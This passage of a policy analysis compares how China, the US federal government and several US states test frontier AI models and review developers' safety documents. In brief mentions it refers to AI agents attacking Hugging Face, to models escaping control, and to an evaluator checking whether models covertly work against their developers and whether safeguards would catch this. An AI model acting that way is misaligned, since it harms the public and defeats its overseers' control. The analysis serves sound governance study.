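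| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

Fixed minimums make it easier to tell when a company has tested too little. A Chinese company that asked its model only 100 of the 1,000 required questions would plainly have departed from the standard, whereas the hypothetical developer that cut its tests short could argue that nobody had told it how many attempts to complete.

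The 90% threshold applies to all the questions together, so a model can pass while failing every question about a serious danger. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 20 about endangering people's health. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. If the model gave a dangerous answer to all ten and an acceptable answer to everything else, it would score 99%. The standard also gives a defamatory sentence the same weight as instructions that could get someone killed. An average like this may be adequate for offensive content, where each bad answer usually does limited harm, but it would be a poor test for rare and catastrophic failures.

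In practice, the standard is a benchmark for filings, but its list of risks and its test methods are in appendices labelled "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Preparing for the test

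Companies know the risk categories, the sample sizes and the required results in advance, and can write the questions themselves. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it doesn't require them to keep these questions out of the final assessment.

Suppose a model gives prohibited answers to 20% of questions it hasn't seen before. The company trains it on its own 2,000 questions until it answers 96% of them acceptably, then draws 1,000 of those questions for the assessment. The model passes comfortably, but if it has learned little beyond those questions, it will still give prohibited answers to almost a fifth of new ones.

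Companies can also practise on test questions written by others. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) cites a public test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped to draft the standard, as did companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Private firms also sell testing. The security firm Yongxin Zhicheng claims to have more than 5 million test cases and to advise model makers on how to fix the problems it finds, according to Huanqiu's *永信至诚深度参编《人工智能安全风险测评(2025 年)》白皮书正式发布* (2025), which reads like the firm's own publicity.

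A company that trains its chatbot to avoid prohibited content is complying with the CAC's rules, but preparing for the test makes a high score weaker evidence of how the model will behave with real users. Officials could largely solve this by testing with their own secret questions. They do test models during the consultations, but the public doesn't know which questions they use or how often a model fails.

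### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test to this warning. The 2025 standard omits the warning, and none of its 31 risks specifically concerns weapons, cyberattacks by the model or loss of control. It does tell companies to protect the model itself against attacks and hidden backdoors.

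A strict assessor could still count instructions for making a nerve agent as a danger to national security or to someone's health. But the test would show only whether the model gives a prohibited answer to a particular question, not what it could do for someone who got round its refusals or what it might do by itself as an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese rules cover training data and outputs but not AI agents.

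China has added other rules since the standard came out. In September 2025 TC260 published a guide to generative AI emergencies, which sorts incidents into four levels of severity. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, providers must immediately report some of the more serious incidents, such as those that affect more than 10,000 users. Mondaq gives serious violations of socialist core values and large data leaks as examples. In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include a clause on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety.

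Of the new proposals, an August 2025 draft on ethics reviews comes closest to addressing loss of control. It would require an additional expert review for certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. None of these measures adds a test for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks to the filing standard.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats the existing assessment and monitoring requirements as a foundation that China could extend to more severe threats. This seems right for the procedure, because providers already expect to submit documents and wait, but the tests would have to change much more. Officials would need experts who can judge a model's capabilities, and the review would have to start earlier to cover models that a company uses only internally. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the Chinese state research institute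 CAICT, acknowledges that AI safety testing is becoming harder and that traditional management mechanisms don't fit the technology well.

A general AI law could make these changes. It has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, and the national planning agency called for faster work on it in July 2026. China had not passed it by October.

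## US federal testing of models before release

The US government also tests some AI models before release but, unlike in China, developers can decline. The federal tests mainly measure hacking ability, which the Chinese filing standard doesn't cover. No federal AI law lets an agency order a developer to correct a system card or safety framework, though two bills in Congress would give the government more influence over developers.

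### From testing agreements to an executive order

Federal testing began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued the tests.

In 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its regular assessments. (Head Topics is a news aggregator, so these details are less certain than an official statement would be.)

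Security agencies now have the leading role. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, 60 days to design a voluntary review framework. They had to consult CAISI's parent institute, but the order doesn't mention CAISI itself.

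The order applies to "covered frontier models". The agencies measure a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as covered. The EU, by contrast, mainly looks at how much computing power a company used to train the model. The order can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but it would miss one whose only dangerous abilities are in biology.

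Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass the test, which Chinese companies can do with their own question banks. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered, and officials may share their assessments with them "as appropriate".

A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The government also helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials may therefore see a model well over 30 days before the public does. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and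 Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30-day period limits how early the government gets access to a model. The order doesn't require officials to reach a decision, so a developer could presumably release the model on day 31 without hearing from them.

### What the White House has disclosed

An official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The administration planned to brief companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework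 to resemble the tests already under way. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described it as a set of voluntary tests of hacking ability.

The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

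OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review "productive". It is unclear from Altman's remark and the government's statements whether officials asked for changes before the release. They may well have, since security testers normally tell a company about the weaknesses they find, but the public has no way to check.

### Is the review really voluntary?

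The review is not legally mandatory, though some news reports have described it that way. The order calls the framework voluntary throughout, and it rules out using the section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission before release. Congress could still create such a requirement.

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary among the open questions. A developer might reasonably hesitate to refuse, because the federal government is a large customer and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers over a company intact. A developer that takes part also gets a say in which partners receive its model first.

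Because nobody has to disclose which companies took part in testing, a company that quietly declines won't face much public criticism. The pressure to participate therefore depends mostly on what officials say in private, and it is probably stronger for a company with large government contracts than for one without any.

### Testing the model without reviewing the documents

The order doesn't mention system cards, safety frameworks or test records. Government testers may read these documents to prepare, but nobody has to decide whether they are accurate. In terms of the six powers an agency could have, the framework lets officials examine a model if its developer agrees but gives them no power over its safety documents.

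A hacking benchmark would be irrelevant to the invented developer that stopped its laboratory tests after 20 of 200 attempts. If the company had made the same kind of unsupported claim about hacking, and the NSA found the model far more capable than the company had suggested in its system card, the NSA could tell the company but couldn't order a correction. It might also be unable to tell the public, because the order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

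The NSA knows things about real cyberattacks that no developer does, and a secret test by people with that knowledge could reveal a danger that the company's own tests missed. But such a test wouldn't show whether the company reports its own tests honestly.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, after the summer's attacks by AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety plan with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it a self-regulatory framework. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls, the procedures a company uses to monitor its own models. The accord is only "morally binding", so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

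On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce by 31 December a process for ensuring that their models don't get into digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

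The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards exist, and the board committee could be reviewing compliance with rules that the company adopted the same week. These problems may be temporary, but they make the first reviews unlikely to be very informative.

OpenAI has linked the accord to agreements it signed in November with four outside evaluators, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

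Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, test data and technical documentation, and question the engineers. Someone with that access might well notice 180 missing attempts. Their work is closer to a review of the documents than anything the federal government does under the June order. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and the government has no power to make the company act on what they find.

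### Who could order what?

The main proposals for a federal law differ in who would do the reviewing and what happens if the reviewer is unhappy.

| Proposal | Who reviews, and what | What the government could order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI tests the model and its safeguards | No changes, because CAISI only recommends them |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private bodies assess the framework and safeguards | Courts could enforce the act's duties, and the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model in an emergency |
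| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | The NSA tests the model | The developer would generally have to follow NSA recommendations before release |

OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the executive order. Khan (2026) goes through it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo CAISI's tests before public release, once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its response to them.

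Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule. She thinks it could work for most risks, because companies care about their reputation and might have to pay for severe harm. She finds it much weaker for catastrophes, because court-awarded damages can't undo a biological attack.

### When the tester misses the deadline

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish testing on time, even if CAISI was short of staff or computers. Khan objects that this would weaken the testing requirement most when CAISI was busiest. She suggests more funding or a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

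The American AI Security Act contains a similar rule. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government still hadn't finished, the developer could release the model.

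Suppose the NSA can review only one model at a time and each review takes 25 days. Three developers submit models on the same day. The NSA finishes the first review on day 25 and the second on day 50, but would not finish the third until day 75. The third developer can release its model on day 60, when the review is less than half finished. It gets this exception only because its model was last in the queue.

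Making the third developer wait until its review is finished would delay it by only 15 days in this example, and the FDA follows the same rule with drugs. But if the NSA lost half its reviewers, that rule could delay models for months, and the government could block a company by never finishing the review. A deadline protects developers from this, and Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim.

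Her extension seems the better compromise, particularly if the review period also pauses while the agency waits for the developer's answers. HSE can postpone its decisions on oil platforms for the same reason. Without such a rule, a developer could use up the review period by handing over its test records slowly.

Before the deadline, though, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would generally let a developer release a model only if it had implemented the NSA's recommendations. The developer would also have to give the NSA information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, so the NSA could compare the company's claims with the agency's own results. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and a substantial modification would require another review.

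The NSA could presumably recommend that the hypothetical developer finish its 200 attempts. It is less clear that the agency could insist on a more honest sentence in the system card, because the review is meant to find dangerous capabilities. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

### Court orders and resident examiners

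Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework modelled on aviation regulation. Khan notes that under this framework, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's draft bill, however, would require a court order to do so, and would allow it only above a high threshold of harm. A wrong statement about a fairly harmless model would be unlikely to reach that threshold, so this power would rarely help to correct a safety document.

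*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, relies on hazard levels and resident examiners, officials who work inside the company as some supervisors do at large banks. Resident examiners could suit the review of safety documents better than a short test before release. Before anyone had written the system card, an examiner could ask why the laboratory tests had stopped after 20 attempts. But examiners who spend years among a company's staff may start to share their assumptions, such as the belief that the Nimrod aircraft was safe anyway.

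### The FRONTIER Act's private reviewers

Of these proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals most directly with developers' documents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

The duties would depend on the size of the company. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it by the time of release. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year. In her analysis of OpenAI's similar proposal, Khan points out that such audits test whether a company follows its own framework,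 but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified.

The bill would also require "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. This verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's actual safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The review would also cover models that the company uses only internally, which the EU's model reports may never cover.

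The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording before the government sees it. Each report would have to list any deficiencies and recommend corrections to the framework or the safeguards.

A company that received a report on 1 March would have until 15 March to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have up to seven days to give an opinion on whether this was enough. The company would have to send the Under Secretary its own report, including that opinion, by 31 March. This is much faster than the EPA's procedure for chemical plants.

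But no clause plainly requires the company to make the corrections. The company must report its response, and it can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to report or for a material misrepresentation. If it truthfully reports that it disagrees and will do nothing, it seems to have met its reporting duty.

Some of the bill's wording supports reading a verifier's recommendations as binding. It refers to "corrective action obligations" and requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But those rules concern the licensing of verifiers, so they may be about corrections by the verifier. Another clause protects a verifier from losing its licence if it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them, so the drafters evidently expected that some developers might refuse. One added sentence could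 make the recommendations binding or clarify that they aren't.

The public would learn about some disagreements. A company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular assessment within 30 days, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that officials consider too broad. But this duty doesn't cover the verifier's later opinion on the company's response, so readers might see that a verifier had asked for a stronger framework without learning whether the response satisfied the verifier.

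Verifiers would have some reason to be strict, since they could lose their licence if they failed to warn about inadequate safeguards in a model they had assessed. The bill also protects them from most lawsuits. Even so, the developer would hire the verifier, and Khan doubts that private verifiers are necessary when there are only about five frontier developers, which government staff could assess directly. Private verifiers make more sense when officials have too much work, as they might if every internal use and new version needed its own review.

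### What courts and the Commerce Secretary could order

The FRONTIER Act gives the government one clear way to get a document corrected. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in its report on a model, or "convey a false impression". The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply, and for a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

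The hypothetical developer would probably have broken this rule. Its sentence about novices may be true, but it gives a false impression of the test because it doesn't mention the 180 missing attempts. The company could argue in its defense that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. If it lost, the court could order it to correct the report, and the model could stay on the market.

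A court could order a large developer to publish a missing part of its framework, such as how it identifies risk thresholds, but it might not be able to enforce the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks. The clause on penalties and injunctions covers violations of the bill's section on transparency, and the minimum requirements are in a different section. A developer might argue that a framework with all the listed parts is legal even if it falls short of those requirements. The EU has a similar problem with its power to request corrections.

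The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including its development or internal use, if there were an imminent risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding for each. An order could depend on particular safeguards, so the Secretary could in effect require the company to add them.

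An emergency order would restrict a model, not correct a safety document. It would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill therefore leaves a large gap between a verifier's recommendation, which a company can apparently refuse, and the power to switch off a model about to cause a disaster.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the American AI Security Act appears to have passed either chamber of Congress by early December 2026. If enacted, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. That restriction has no delayed start, whereas companies would have at least a year to publish a framework under the federal rules. When OpenAI proposed replacing state laws, Khan warned that the old rules could disappear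 before the new ones work. The word "new" might preserve existing state laws, but their opponents would surely argue otherwise in court.

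## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers' safety documents while Congress debates the issue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine developers that violate their framework or mislead the public about it, but no official has the power under the law to order a developer to improve a weak one.

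### What large developers must publish

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts for a different policy. SB 53 followed their recommendations. In an analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

According to AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An incident counts only if the model contributes to it by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction,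 by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from internal use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can lower its standards up to 30 days before it explains why.

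The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

The EU asks for much more than a summary. Signatories of its Code of Practice must give the AI Office all the relevant test results, with samples. In California, the hypothetical developer that stopped its laboratory tests after 20 of 200 attempts could summarise them in a sentence, and no clause specifically requires it to state the number of attempts.

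Companies may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check whether the redactions were justified.

### What the state receives in confidence

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

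Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default is every three months, but a company can choose another reasonable schedule. This fills a gap in the EU's system of model reports.

The law requires the office to review the incident reports, but not the summaries on internal use. The office also has no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, so a company could decline if an official found its summary unconvincing and asked for more. The public can't read the summaries because they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

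### Penalties for broken promises and misleading statements

Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Even for a company with only $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% or more under the EU's AI Act. Several violations could cost more, but the law doesn't specify how to count them.

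SB 53 bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

| What a large developer does | Can the attorney general seek a penalty under SB 53? |
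|---|---|
| Leaves one of the ten subjects out of its framework | Yes |
| Breaks a commitment in its framework | Yes |
| Makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes, unless it acted in good faith and reasonably |
| Sets a weak threshold, publishes it and follows it | No |
| Weakens its framework and publishes a justification in time | No |

The hypothetical developer would be in some legal trouble, because its claim is misleading without any mention of the missing 180 attempts. If its framework promised 200 attempts, it also broke its own commitment. The attorney general would still have to learn about the unfinished test, most likely from an employee. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, explains that all employees based in California are protected from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of SB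 53.

### Can anyone order a better framework?

SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk or let any official reject a company's risk threshold. Suppose a company writes in its framework that it will treat a model as dangerous only if novices complete a dangerous laboratory task in 90% of attempts. Biologists might consider this absurdly high, but the company complies with the law if it describes the threshold, follows its framework and reports honestly.

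The attorney general could also use California's Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. That law lets him ask a judge to order a company to stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. If a safety document deceived the public, a judge could presumably order the company to correct it. It would be much harder to change a bad threshold in a framework that deceived no one, because the attorney general would have to persuade the judge that the threshold itself was an unfair business practice.

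A current lawsuit may show how far this law reaches. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His office accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

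Bonta had opened an investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena. The state says OpenAI answered with some public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has yet tested the allegations. But if the state's account is right, even an official with subpoena power can struggle to get a developer's records. The Office of Emergency Services would presumably struggle more, since SB 53 gives it no subpoena power.

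### How detailed should a framework be?

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, treats the required level of detail as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Under the approach in its title, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. The report defends this as a way to gather evidence before legislators settle on rules that might turn out to be wrong. (One of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.)

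The level of detail in a framework matters because the state can fine a company for breaking it. If the invented developer had promised 200 attempts and a threshold of 5%, stopping after 20 would be a clear breach. It could argue that 20 attempts were appropriate if it had promised only "appropriate testing". Violations are easier to catch when a company describes its plans precisely, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to write something vague.

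A minimum level of detail would remove that advantage, but it is unclear who in California could set one. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can write regulations about which federal incident-reporting rules can replace the state's, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions. Neither power covers the contents of frameworks. The attorney general could argue in court that a very vague framework doesn't "describe" the company's approach, and a few such cases might establish a minimum. Otherwise the legislature would have to set one by amending the law.

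A framework that specifies every test will soon be out of date, and the company will have to keep amending it. A sensible rule might require a company to state its thresholds, the planned size of its main tests and who can approve an exception, but leave the test methods open.

The "verify" half of the approach is less developed than the "trust" half. SB 53 doesn't give the state access to models or test records, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

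### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen find it quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. By requiring more detail, the statute itself addresses part of the vagueness problem.

New York will also have an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and report every year. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

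An annual assessment only lets the New York office comment, though the comments would come from an agency used to criticising banks. The office would need a standard for adequate frameworks and the authority to reject inadequate ones before it could order revisions as bank regulators do.

Illinois's law, SB 315, introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. This improves on California's law because an auditor who compared the invented developer's test logs with its framework could find the missing 180 attempts without waiting for an employee to come forward. But a compliance auditor would have to pass the company with the 90% threshold if it applied that threshold faithfully.

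Tam also mentions Connecticut, which has chosen a narrower law on internal risk reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

### California's auditors and verifiers

In September 2026 Newsom signed dozens of AI bills, including AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private reviewers like those in the FRONTIER Act. Newsom has ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

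The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the second bill as it stood in July, before the legislature finished amending it. A new commission would write two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would test whether an AI system meets state law requirements. An advanced safety standard would test whether it goes substantially further, including whether its safeguards are adequate and its level of risk is appropriate. Any registered auditor could check minimum compliance, but the state would designate only those with proven expertise as verifiers, whom the committee calls "super-auditors".

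Under the advanced standard, a verifier would assess whether a company's thresholds are sound, which SB 53 does not require. The verifier could find a 90% threshold indefensible even if the company followed it perfectly.

The commission would have seven members, including two from businesses that develop or deploy AI, an academic, a workers' representative and the attorney general or a delegate. It would have to review its standards at least once a year. It would write the procedures for suspending or removing auditors who misrepresent their findings, have conflicts of interest or fail to keep adequate records.

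But the July version of SB 813 did not require any developer to undergo an assessment. It also stated that failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make a company liable. The client, usually the company that wants the assessment, would choose and pay the auditor. None of the provisions the committee listed would require a verifier to send its findings to the state. A developer that received an unfavorable report could apparently keep it private, unless another law required disclosure.

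This arrangement gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works at METR, telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. The threat of losing a licence may counteract some of this pressure, but mostly in cases bad enough for the state to notice.

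Other states have considered similar licences. Ohio legislators introduced a bill for a voluntary licence in December 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The same paper observes that many of the American bills acknowledge a lack of standards for assessing AI systems or their verifiers. California's commission will therefore have to write its standards while assessment methods are still unsettled.

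### The recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November in Washington, Newsom presented an 85-page plan that would change much of this. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. One aim is to ensure auditors assess risks accurately instead of producing "regulatory theater", as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) puts it.

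California would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency that large developers would have to meet throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and assess the companies continuously. The verifiers would need sufficient access to the models and would send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A company could then no longer keep an unfavourable report from officials.

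The plan also suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies. This would address the problem Saurous described, because a verifier wouldn't lose its next contract for annoying a developer. Companies would still pay the fees, and the experts would add a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The surcharge would not pay for officials to read the findings.

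Other recommendations would fill gaps in SB 53. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, because a tester who has left the company may be the person most willing to talk about a cancelled test. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

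The most widely reported proposal would let officials order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down.

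The plan would provide a legal standard and a reviewer who reports to the state, both of which SB 53 lacks. A framework with a 90% threshold might fail the baseline standards, depending on what they require. But neither the governor's office nor Jefferson Public Radio describes a procedure for sending a deficient framework back to its developer for revision. Without one, officials might have to choose between a fine and an emergency power meant for much worse situations. The legislature could add one with a short clause modelled on the EPA's audit rule.

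The recommendations aren't binding. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic welcomed the plan's attention to independent evaluation. Congress could still override any resulting state law, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for several kinds of new obligation.

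### Compelled speech and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, so a developer could go to court to challenge an order to publish or revise a safety document. Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would be central to such a case.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X, formerly Twitter, challenged a law that required large social media platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year. The reports had to include, among other things, whether and how a platform defined hate speech, extremism, harassment and disinformation, and how it dealt with them. The court found that these disclosures would make a company reveal its opinions on controversial subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and concluded that this part of the law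 probably failed it.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law on children's online privacy and safety. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report on whether the design could expose them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court found that this requirement, too, was probably unconstitutional, even though the reports would go to the state in confidence. A developer could therefore raise the same objection to a confidential filing.

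There are good reasons to think that the two decisions reach only some safety documents, although a developer's lawyers would surely point out that the requirement in *NetChoice* resembles a hazard assessment. In both cases, the state was asking companies to judge lawful speech, and the judges suspected that the state wanted the companies to remove some of it. A report on whether a model can break into a computer network instead concerns what a product can do. The Ninth Circuit also contrasted the reports on risks to children with a purely factual requirement that businesses count the privacy requests they received. Under an older Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer* (1985), the government has more freedom to require factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own products or services.

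SB 53 seems fairly safe by these standards. It requires a developer to describe its own approach without imposing the state's view of what is dangerous, and it covers weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice also requires companies to assess "harmful manipulation". An American law that copied this would require something closer to the reports in *X Corp.*, because people disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation.

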